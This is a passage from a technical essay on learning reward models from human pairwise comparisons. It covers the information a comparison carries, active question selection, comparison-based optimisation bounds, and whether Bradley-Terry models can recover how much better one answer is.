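*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer match. The same annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. The strength and direction of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of this agreement comes from the procedure, because people who have just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 are unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one.

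Even so, the comparisons added information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues also tried turning ratings into comparisons by taking the higher-rated answer as the winner. In early experiments, these worked less well for training a Bradley-Terry model than comparisons people had made directly. The thousands of ordered pairs that a set of ratings implies may therefore not match the choices people would make when they see two options together.

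Agreement between annotators gives less support to comparisons. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the raw preferences scored 0.49. The score rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, after the researchers removed outlying judgements and dropped pairs where the annotators were too far apart or had no clear overall preference. The pairs with no clear preference made up 22% of the sample, and they are the close calls that are hardest to compare.

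The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two answers a higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0%, and the one trained only on which answer was preferred got 91.5%. The second model was slightly better on ordinary chat and on reasoning, but worse on safety and on telling good answers from great ones. When the researchers gave stronger preferences more weight in training, the score rose to 92.7%. Plain comparisons therefore produced the lowest score of the three, even though RewardBench measures only whether the model puts the answers in the right order, which should suit a model trained on comparisons.

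The differences are small, and combining the two kinds of label worked better than using either alone. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the weighted preferences reached 93.7%. White and colleagues had proposed the same order for robots.

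## How much one comparison tells the learner

A choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information. Most answers give less, because people make mistakes and because the learner can often guess what they will choose. The 900 comparisons used to teach Hopper to backflip therefore almost certainly carried fewer than 900 bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an answer measures how unpredictable it is. If option A wins with probability $p$, the entropy of the answer $Y$, in bits, is

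$$H(Y) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the learner expects one of two answers with probability $p$, the comparison can give it at most 1 bit of information when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9, and none when the answer is certain. A third option such as "equally good" raises the maximum to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which is reached only when all three answers are equally likely.

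An unpredictable answer can still be useless. Suppose someone can't tell two plates of eggs apart and tosses a coin. The answer has one bit of entropy, and the learner finds out nothing about what the person likes. Mutual information corrects for this. It subtracts the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the person's reward function $R$:

$$I(Y; R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

For the coin toss, this is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the person never makes mistakes and the learner can't predict the answer at all, it is $1 - 0 = 1$. If the person picks the wrong option 10% of the time, it is at most $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$.

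The labellers who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each pair of answers had a correct order and each labeller made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 16% of the time. This figure is rough because some of the disagreement was probably a difference of taste. For several error rates, the table gives the ceiling on information per comparison and the fewest comparisons that could reliably identify one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, which takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits.

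| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers to find one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 16% | 0.37 | 28 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 50% | 0 | impossible |

Ten perfect answers are enough to identify one of 1,000 candidates only if every question splits the remaining candidates about in half. If 990 of the 1,000 candidates agree on a question, the answer provides an average of 0.08 bits of information, even if the person answering is never wrong.

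Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's error rate depends on the gap in reward between the two options. Suppose the size of the gap is known and each option is equally likely to be better. One answer gives the learner 0.16 bits of information if the gap is 1, 0.47 bits if it is 2 and 0.94 bits if it is 5. Comparing options with similar rewards is therefore a poor use of a person's time if the aim is to find out which is better.

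### Counting pairs instead of bits

A ranking of nine answers without ties carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits, because nine answers have 362,880 possible orders. The ranking contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the learner can already infer that A beats C. Similarly, sorting 100 segments evenly into ten classes implies 4,500 ordered pairs, but 100 ten-class ratings carry at most 332 bits. That is still over three times the 100-bit maximum for 100 separate comparisons.

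Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present SeqRank, a method for getting more training data from each answer. SeqRank compares each new segment with either the previous one or the best so far, then adds every pair whose order follows from the answers. They define feedback efficiency as the number of labelled pairs per answer. On average, comparing with the previous segment gives about 1.39 pairs per answer, and comparing with the best so far gives close to 2 after many answers.

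Comparing each new segment with the best so far orders more pairs than comparing unrelated segments, but it can provide fewer bits. If segments arrive in random order, the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance of beating the best of the first nine, so the result is easy to predict and carries 0.47 bits. Over ten segments, the nine answers carry about 6.2 bits in total and give the order of 14 pairs on average. Nine comparisons of unrelated pairs could carry up to 9 bits and would give the order of 9 pairs.

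Comparing with the best so far collects fewer bits about the overall order than ordinary pairwise comparison, yet it produced better policies. Hwang and colleagues report a 29% higher average reward on simulated walking tasks and a 25% higher success rate on robot-arm tasks. One possible reason is that these questions concentrate on the best behaviour, which matters more to the policy than the exact order of the bad attempts. The extra implied pairs may also make the reward model easier to fit.

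### Choosing the next question

A learner can get closer to the one-bit ceiling by choosing its questions carefully. The method that Biyik and colleagues use keeps a set of plausible reward functions, each described by a list of weights $w$, and scores every candidate question by the mutual information between its answer and the weights:

$$\sum_{Y} \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[ P(Y \mid w) \log_2 \frac{P(Y \mid w)}{\mathbb{E}_{w'}[P(Y \mid w')]} \right]$$

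The numerator is the probability of an answer under one reward function, and the denominator is the average probability of that answer across all the reward functions in the set. A question scores well when different reward functions assign high probability to different answers.

Suppose the egg-cooking robot has four equally likely guesses about what its owner wants, and the owner picks the plate they like less 5% of the time when the difference is clear. The robot could ask about:

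- **A soft plate and a firm plate**, where two guesses favour each. The answer is worth 0.71 bits.
- **A salted plate and an unsalted plate**, where three guesses favour salt. The answer is worth 0.56 bits.
- **A good plate and a burnt plate**, where all four guesses favour the good one. The answer is worth nothing, because the robot can already predict it as well as anyone could.
- **Two almost identical plates**, where every guess gives even odds. This is also worth nothing, since the answer is a coin toss.

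Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that very different items, like very similar ones, are hard to compare, because people lose common ground for comparison. The usual model, with constant noise, favours pairs that are as far apart as possible. Their model adds more noise to items further from the person's ideal, so it favours a moderate distance. Their method centres each pair on the current best estimate of that ideal and separates the two items in the direction where the estimate is least certain.

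Choosing questions carefully takes computing time. Biyik and colleagues note that the program has to solve an optimisation problem and draw a new sample of reward functions for every question, while the person waits. Participants in an earlier study complained about the delay. Choosing several questions at once is faster, but the highest-scoring questions are often nearly the same. If the robot asks about the soft and firm plates twice, each question scores 0.71 bits by itself, but the pair scores only 0.88 bits, even if the owner's mistakes are independent. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose batches that are both informative and varied.

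### Bits about the wrong things

A question can yield a lot of information about the reward without helping the robot cook better. Suppose the reward has ten weights and each must be learned to within one part in 100. That takes about 66 bits. If seven of the weights concern duck eggs and the kitchen only ever has hen's eggs, the robot needs only the other three weights, or about 20 bits, to cook well. A learner that maximises information about all ten weights will keep asking about duck eggs.

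In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that maximising mutual information gives the learner credit for telling apart the many sets of weights that produce the same behaviour. It also ignores where the robot will use the reward. A robot might learn from comparisons in a simulator and then work in a real kitchen, where different weights matter.

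Ellis and colleagues' alternative starts with a measure $f$ of how well two reward functions agree on whatever the designer cares about, such as how they rank a set of behaviours. The program then picks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions agreeing as much as possible under $f$. Once they all rank the behaviours the same way, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain. Choosing questions by mutual information is a special case of this method, for one particular $f$. Ellis and colleagues report results up to 85% better than the previous leading method at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The improvement came from asking different questions, and each answer still gave at most one bit.

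Comparisons can also have less to supply when the robot already has information from another source. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has seen a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a knife across a kitchen. People can't attend to everything, so the demonstrations might show clearly that the robot should avoid the stove but not how far it should stay from people. Earlier methods start from everything the demonstrations seem to imply, so they use their first questions to correct mistakes. The new method keeps the robot confident about what the person demonstrated well, makes it uncertain about what they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, telling people which features to focus on when they answered also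 helped.

### Bits per minute

In White and colleagues' user study, each rating or comparison could give at most one bit of information. Participants made about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so ratings would give more information per minute if every answer gave a full bit.

But a rating gives a full bit only if "good" and "bad" are equally likely, and early in training nearly every segment is bad. The table below is a calculation from those two speeds, not a result from the study. The calculation uses assumed proportions of bad segments and no mistakes. The last two columns differ in how well people are assumed to compare two segments that would get the same label.

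| Segments that are bad | Ratings, bits per minute | Comparisons, if people can order every pair | Comparisons, if people guess when both are good or both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 12.3 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

Once about 85% of segments get the same label, a rating gives the learner less information than the most a comparison can provide. Comparisons avoid this loss if people can tell bad segments from worse ones, because the better segment is equally likely to be on either side of the screen. If people can't tell them apart, comparisons give less information than ratings at every proportion in the table. When 90% of segments are bad, 81% of randomly chosen pairs contain two bad ones, so the person has to guess on most questions.

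With the speed advantage that White and colleagues measured, ratings could therefore have provided more or less information than comparisons, depending on what the learner was doing at the time. A researcher could settle this for a particular task by recording how often people use each label and how consistently they answer repeated comparisons.

### Comparisons against noisy measurements

The ceiling limits how much information an answer can contain, but a learner may not be able to use much more anyway. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) compares two ways of finding the best settings for something with $n$ adjustable parts, such as a hearing aid. In one, the program tries a setting and gets a number that measures how good it is, plus random noise. In the other, it tries two settings and finds out only which is better, with some chance of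 a wrong answer.

They assume that the chance of a correct answer is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\left\{\delta_0,\; \mu\,|f(x) - f(y)|^{\kappa - 1}\right\}$$

where $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the true costs and the other symbols are constants. If $\kappa = 1$, people are equally reliable on easy and close calls. If $\kappa = 2$, their advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the difference. This is what happens when someone compares two readings with bell-curve noise, and it also describes the Bradley-Terry model, where the advantage is about a quarter of the gap in reward when the gap is small.

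They also assume that the cost is strongly convex and that there is a limit to how sharply it curves. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and no flat areas where the program could get stuck.

With $\kappa = 2$, Jamieson and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove the same rate for noisy numerical scores, so switching from comparisons to scores doesn't improve the rate in this setting. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many answers of either kind. With noisy gradients, which give the slope in every direction at once, it would take only ten times as many.

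Near the bottom of the bowl, two settings differ so little that a measured difference is mostly noise, and its exact size adds little information to the one bit that gives its sign. For bell-curve noise of known size, a standard calculation shows that estimating a small difference from signs alone takes $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many pairs of readings as estimating it from the numbers. When the noise is small compared with the difference, the numbers are much more informative than the signs.

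The algorithm that uses comparisons works as follows:

1. It picks one of the $n$ parts at random and holds the others fixed.
2. It compares settings of that part until it has found a range that must contain the best one.
3. It compares points within the range and discards the portion that can't contain the best setting, until the range is short enough.
4. It moves to the setting it found and picks another part at random.

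Because any answer may be wrong, the algorithm repeats each question until the result is reliable enough. If people are right 60% of the time instead of 70%, their advantage over guessing halves, and the number of repeats needed roughly quadruples. Two points on opposite sides of the bowl might also have the same height, and then no number of repeats would distinguish them. The algorithm therefore compares several evenly spaced points, since a bowl can't have the same height at three of them.

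Repeating a comparison helps when errors are random, but a person who misjudges a pair of clips once will probably misjudge it again, so repeated answers may not correct the mistake. The guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters, $n$, grows. The error that Jamieson and colleagues can guarantee is larger than their lower bound by a factor of $n$, which matters little for a hearing aid with five dials but a great deal for a neural network.

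If people were equally reliable on every question, however close the options, the error would shrink much faster, at a rate between $e^{-c\sqrt{T/n}}$ and $e^{-cT/n}$ for some constant $c$. Comparisons would then reduce error faster than noisy numerical answers, but only because they would lack the noise that makes close questions hard.

### Faster and slower cases

Comparisons can achieve a faster rate than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cauwet and Teytaud (2016), in *Noisy Optimization*, reach $1/T$, the rate for gradients, when the objective is quadratic and the type of noise is known in advance. Their method compares points that are far apart and counts how often each wins.

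Suppose the best setting $x^*$ lies between −1 and 1, the loss of a setting is its squared distance from $x^*$, and each reading of the loss has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The setting 1 then beats the setting −1 with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{8}\,x^*)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If 1 wins 71.4% of the time, $x^*$ must be about 0.2, so the program can find the best setting without trying it.

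This doesn't contradict the lower bound that Jamieson and colleagues proved. In the problems their proof uses, the program may search only a small region around the best setting. That region shrinks as the number of answers grows, so the program can't compare distant points. Cauwet and Teytaud also found that their algorithm can do worse with less noise. If 1 beats −1 every time, the win rate no longer shows where the best setting lies between them, and in their experiments the algorithm stopped improving near the best setting.

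In *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) assume that a person's answers are always right, but they don't assume any particular reward function. At each step, their method finds $d - 1$ directions in which the person is close to indifferent, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parts. It then moves towards better options along the remaining direction, which is the one that changes the person's satisfaction fastest.

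Finding this direction to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d \log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, and Scheinberg and Xiong prove that no method can do much better than $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Counting bits gives a similar figure, since specifying a direction with 100 components to within 1% takes roughly 660 bits. The limit of one bit per comparison is a real constraint here. A gradient gives the whole direction at once, but a program that uses comparisons must build it up bit by bit, and must do so again at every step.

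Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, use a less demanding method that allows for mistaken answers. Their program makes a small random change, asks whether the result is better, and moves in that direction if it is or in the opposite direction if it isn't. They don't assume a bowl-shaped (convex) objective, so they can only show that the program approaches a point where the slope is close to zero, which may not be a good solution in a non-convex problem. Their bound on the slope falls with more comparisons until it reaches a floor set by the noise. The proof also contains a term for the size of the random change, which they keep constant, so the bound has a floor even without noise.

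The method was tested on a simulated controller with one adjustable number, in ten trials at each of two noise levels. It approached the best setting but slowed as it got closer, because each step was the same size and the steps increasingly cancelled out.

In these methods, each comparison directly adjusts what is being optimized. In reward learning, the policy trains against the reward model instead, so the person only has to supply enough information to describe the task, not to set every parameter of the policy.

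### From comparisons to a trained policy

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. They take an ordinary algorithm that learns from numerical rewards and put an interface between it and the person. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of some behaviour, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than a fixed reference behaviour. If they do, the interface returns a number without querying the person. If they don't, it has the person compare the two behaviours many times, works out the difference in reward from how often the person prefers each one, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

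With this interface, the algorithm needs the same amount of practice in its environment to find a nearly optimal policy as it would with numerical rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurately it must be learned, and doesn't necessarily grow with the amount of practice. Christiano and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where people judged less than 1% of what the learner did.

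The proof requires the true reward function to be among the candidates the interface starts with, and the algorithm to tolerate small errors in its rewards. It also requires the interface to have the link function, the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing each option. For the Bradley-Terry model, this is the logistic function. The slope of the link function must never fall below some positive number $\alpha$.

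The number of questions in Wang and colleagues' bound grows with $1/\alpha^2$. For the logistic function, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if rewards never differ by more than 1, but about 22,600 if they can differ by 5. When the gap is that large, people choose the better option 99% of the time, and a slightly larger or smaller gap hardly changes that rate, so the interface needs a huge number of answers to measure the gap. Wang and colleagues say that learning from preferences takes little or no extra work, which is true of practice in the environment but not always of the questions a person must answer. A program could avoid some of these questions by choosing a reference closer to the behaviour being judged, but their interface uses the same one throughout.

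The interface also repeats the same question and treats the answers as independent. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, because a person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

People's preferences may not fit any reward function. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a randomized one, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. They show that existing methods for two-player games can find one by having two copies of the learner compete for the person's preference.

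They also prove that some problems remain unsolvable however many comparisons the learner collects. If the learner doesn't know the link function, it may be unable to identify the best policy even when there are only two possible link functions. The same can happen if people never make mistakes. Suppose one robot cook always makes decent eggs, and another makes perfect eggs half the time and burns the rest. A person who always prefers perfect to decent and decent to burnt will give the same answers whether decent eggs are nearly as good as perfect ones or barely better than burnt ones. The reliable cook is better in the first case, but the unreliable one is better in the second. The learner therefore can't work out which cook to choose from any number of these comparisons, even though each answer can provide a full bit of information.

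## Whether comparisons show how much better one option is

A chatbot developer often has to accept worse answers to some prompts in exchange for better answers to others. If a round of training improves the medical advice but makes a few poems worse, the developer needs to know how large each change is.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two prompts, each an improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three pairwise comparisons, although its improvements total only 0.4 against Model A's 100.

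A policy that gave Model A's medical answer and Model B's other two answers would avoid the choice between the models. A learner could build it from the order alone by taking the preferred answer to each prompt. But a neural network can't always change one answer without changing others, and the penalty for drift limits how far training can move it. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. They take this as evidence of trade-offs between prompts. Some of those examples may have wrong labels, though, and an improving model's loss on those should rise.

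### A hospital and a poetry magazine

Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 is a proof that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from order alone. The argument is short:

1. Two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better medical answer and Model B gives the better poem.
2. A hospital and a poetry magazine agree on which medical answer is better and which poem is better. The hospital cares more about medicine, so it prefers Model A overall. The magazine cares more about poems, so it prefers Model B.
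3. When they compare the answers prompt by prompt, the hospital and the magazine produce identical data, however many comparisons they make.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

The theorem applies to DPO, ordinary reward modelling and any future method that uses only the order of answers to each prompt. But it shows only that an algorithm must fail for somebody, and an algorithm that counts wins could still be right most of the time. The proof also assumes that nobody picks the worse answer by mistake, and this assumption matters a great deal.

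### Prompts as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use an analogy to elections to study how much a developer can lose by relying on order. They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in its initial training, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. In the analogy, each query is a voter, and the strategies are candidates ranked by how well they would answer that query. The model has to use one strategy, or one random mixture of strategies, for all the queries it can't tell apart. These queries are like an electoral district whose voters share a representative.

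In their simplest example, a model can't tell three queries apart and must choose one of three strategies for all of them. The table gives one version with specific numbers.

| Strategy | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

The last column shows the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Zhao and colleagues use it because earlier research found that standard reward learning is equivalent to this rule. Strategy A has the highest Borda count, although strategy C has the highest total value. C is a compromise candidate that never comes first but is good for everyone.

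A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every query would rank the strategies in the same order as before, but A would be the best choice. No rule based only on the rankings can choose the best strategy in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some set of values for which the best model the algorithm could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes, provided that there are far more possible queries than strategies or types of query that the model can distinguish.

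A small version of the construction shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and 1,000 queries that all look alike to the model. The queries form ten groups of 100, and each group has a different favourite strategy. Given all the rankings, the algorithm chooses a mixture of strategies. Because there are ten favourites, the mixture must use at least one of them no more than 10% of the time.

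Suppose the neglected group's favourite strategy is worth 1 on each of that group's queries and any other strategy is worth almost nothing there, while every strategy is worth about 0.01 on each of the other 900 queries. These values are consistent with the rankings the algorithm saw. The total value from the algorithm's model is at most about $100 \times 0.1 + 900 \times 0.01 = 19$. A model that always used the neglected group's favourite would get 109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

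This is a worst case, with values as unfavourable as possible for the algorithm's choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when language models learn to reason. A model that often stops to check its work wastes time on easy problems but does better on problems it would otherwise get wrong, so checking could be a compromise candidate.

To test this, they took questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and generated correct answers with and without backtracking. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, as the labeller. With standard instructions, it chose the direct answer on 78% of the MATH questions and the backtracking answer on 22%. On LiveBench, it chose the direct answer on 52% and the backtracking answer on 41%. With minimal instructions, it chose the direct answer on 94% of the MATH questions and 70% of the LiveBench questions.

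However, the experiment covers only half of the pattern. Both answers were correct, so it leaves out cases where backtracking saves the model from a mistake and the backtracking answer should win the comparison. The judge was also an AI, and the researchers did not train a model on its preferences to see whether backtracking disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that a little numerical feedback helps a lot. They cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor if it can also query some numerical values. The number of values required grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples it.

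### What people's mistakes reveal

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem and the square-root result both assume that people always choose the better option. Real labellers don't, and defenders of comparisons can reply that the Bradley-Terry model infers preference strength from their mistakes. If a proportion $p$ of people choose A, the gap in reward is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This works on Whitfill and Slocum's example. Suppose 1,000 people compare the two models' answers to each prompt, and the improvements of 0.2, 0.2 and 100 are differences in Bradley-Terry reward. About 550 people choose Model B's answer to each of the two minor prompts, which gives estimated gaps of about 0.2. All 1,000 choose Model A's medical answer. The learner can't measure that gap, since even with a gap of 10, people would choose Model B's answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons. But the choices show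 with 95% confidence that the gap is at least 5.8, far more than Model B's combined advantage of 0.4, so the learner picks Model A.

The hospital and the magazine would also no longer produce identical data, because the hospital would make fewer mistakes about medicine than the magazine and more mistakes about poems.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, with enough data, fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs people compare, as long as some set of rewards could have produced those probabilities. The differences in reward can then be calculated from the probabilities using the Bradley-Terry formula. Theorem 4.1 therefore doesn't rule out learning preference strength from comparisons when people make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

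### One label per pair

The calculation above used 1,000 answers for each pair, but training data for language models usually has one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from competing chatbots. Its 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. In a typical reward-learning dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons.

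Whitfill and Slocum argue that nobody can recover a choice frequency from one choice. This is true of an isolated pair, but a reward model can pool similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different pairs, each judged once, in which only one answer has a spelling mistake, and people choose the correctly spelled answer in 900 of them. The reward model can learn that a spelling mistake lowers the reward by about 2.2. Sun and colleagues support this with a proof that a neural network fitted to such data can approximate the true reward up to a constant, assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and that the network's input describes each answer well enough to determine its reward.

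Pooling makes the estimated strength of a preference depend on which pairs the network treats as similar. If the network can't distinguish a dangerous medical error from a harmless one, it will learn the same penalty for both.

### Obvious differences and important ones

Even with unlimited labels, pairwise comparisons can fail to show how much better one option is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If 99.9% of people choose the improved answer in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same value, 6.9.

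The frequency of mistakes measures how easily people can see a difference and how widely they agree about it, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model, each labeller always gives the same answer to the same question, and the randomness comes from differences between labellers. A choice frequency of 73% for A then means that 73% of labellers prefer A. If a question divides people evenly, the estimated gap between the two options is zero, even if people on both sides feel strongly about it.

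The way a developer builds the pairs can also determine the apparent strength. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these datasets perfectly, and the reward it recovers is

$$r(x, y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that answer $y$ comes from the winning source and the losing source. An answer that the strong model gives ten times as often as the weak one gets a reward of 2.3, whether it is about a poem or a drug overdose. The recovered choice probabilities are correct, but the size of the reward reflects how the two sources differ, and nobody had to judge what was at stake.

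### The shape of the noise

The learner needs the right link function to turn a choice frequency into a gap in reward. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, observe that almost all methods assume this function is known, and usually that it is logistic. Researchers studying human choice have also used Gaussian and Cauchy curves, among others. Zhang and Ying write that it is still debatable which describes people best.

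The choice of curve matters most for lopsided pairs. The table shows the gap each curve implies for a given choice frequency, scaled so that a 73% preference is a gap of 1.

| People who choose A | Logistic | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 361 |

The same choices can favor different models overall, depending on the curve used to convert win rates into reward differences. Suppose Model A wins one prompt by 99% to 1%, and Model B wins four other prompts by 73% to 27% each. If we add up the reward differences, Model A comes out ahead by 4.6 to 4 under the logistic curve, but Model B leads by 4 to 3.8 under the Gaussian curve. Under the Cauchy curve, Model A's total is nine times Model B's.

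Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 concerns another possible pattern of mistakes. They suppose that people respond to the ratio of two values instead of the difference, so that the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{u(A)}{u(A) + u(B)}$$

where $u$ is the value of an answer. They call this a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores; the usual formula puts $e^{u}$ in place of $u$. If two medical answers are worth 100 and 1, people choose the better one 99% of the time. If two poems are worth 1 and 0.01, they also choose the better one 99% of the time. The choices therefore reveal the ratio between two answers to the same prompt, but not whether the prompt is important.

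Zhao and colleagues prove that, with this kind of noise, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than the square root. The result is worse even though the learner has more information, because Theorem 3.4 allows some queries to matter far more than others. The square-root result holds even if every query's values must add up to 1. If the values for every query did add up to the same known total, the learner could work them out from their ratios.

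Zhao and colleagues don't test whether people make mistakes in this way. They argue that noise models of the Bradley-Terry type are mostly unverifiable, which is a problem for their own version too. The theorem adds to Wang, Liu and Jin's earlier result on unknown link functions by showing that a learner can know exactly how people make mistakes and still fail to recover preference strength.

There might also be no set of Bradley-Terry rewards that fits people's choices. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time. A 90% preference implies a reward gap of 2.2, so A should be 4.4 above C, and people should choose A over C 99% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in such cases, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones on average, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often. With equal numbers of all three comparisons,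 the best fit puts A 1.6 above B. If the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A only 1.2 above B, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't require preference strength. A developer can have a chatbot write several answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model and show the user the best. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for this purpose needs only order consistency, meaning it ranks the answers as the true reward would. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, but so can other methods, and the researchers propose one that uses ordinary binary classifiers. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets and six levels of labelling noise.

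Their argument works because the best answer can be chosen separately for each prompt, so improving the answer to one prompt doesn't require a worse answer to another. When a policy is trained with the drift penalty described earlier, the size of the reward gap matters even for a single prompt. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. Two reward models that rank the answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

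Another way to avoid measuring strength is to have people compare whole policies. Like the method of Wang, Wang and Johansson, Zhang and Ying's ZSPO improves a policy by small random steps, but it has people compare batches of behaviour from the old and new versions. It uses only their judgment of which version is better, so it doesn't need the link function. If one batch contains better medical advice but worse poems than the other, the people comparing them make the trade-off themselves.

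Theorem 4.1 covers only comparisons between answers to a single prompt, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between policies. These are still ordinal, but they record exactly the preference the developer needs. They are also laborious. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots. ZSPO works with smaller batches, but small changes to a policy are hard to judge, and Zhang and Ying's guarantee gets weaker when people can't tell two batches apart. ZSPO also guarantees only that the policy approaches a point where small changes stop helping.

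### Asking people how much

An alternative is to ask people how strong their preference is, most simply by keeping graded answers such as "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* presents a general method for using these graded labels and proves that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes most methods for graded labels for relying on margins or weights set by hand. Its own method learns these values from the data, and it matched or beat the older methods on tests of chat, reasoning and safety.

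Graded labels are only a rough guide to trade-offs between prompts, since a person might call both a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected overdose "much better". The payments that Whitfill and Slocum ask about provide a finer scale that people already know, and the researchers fit the reward model to the stated amounts by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y'_i) - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the most the labeller would pay to replace answer $y_i$ with answer $y'_i$. They also apply the same idea to DPO, which they call CDPO.

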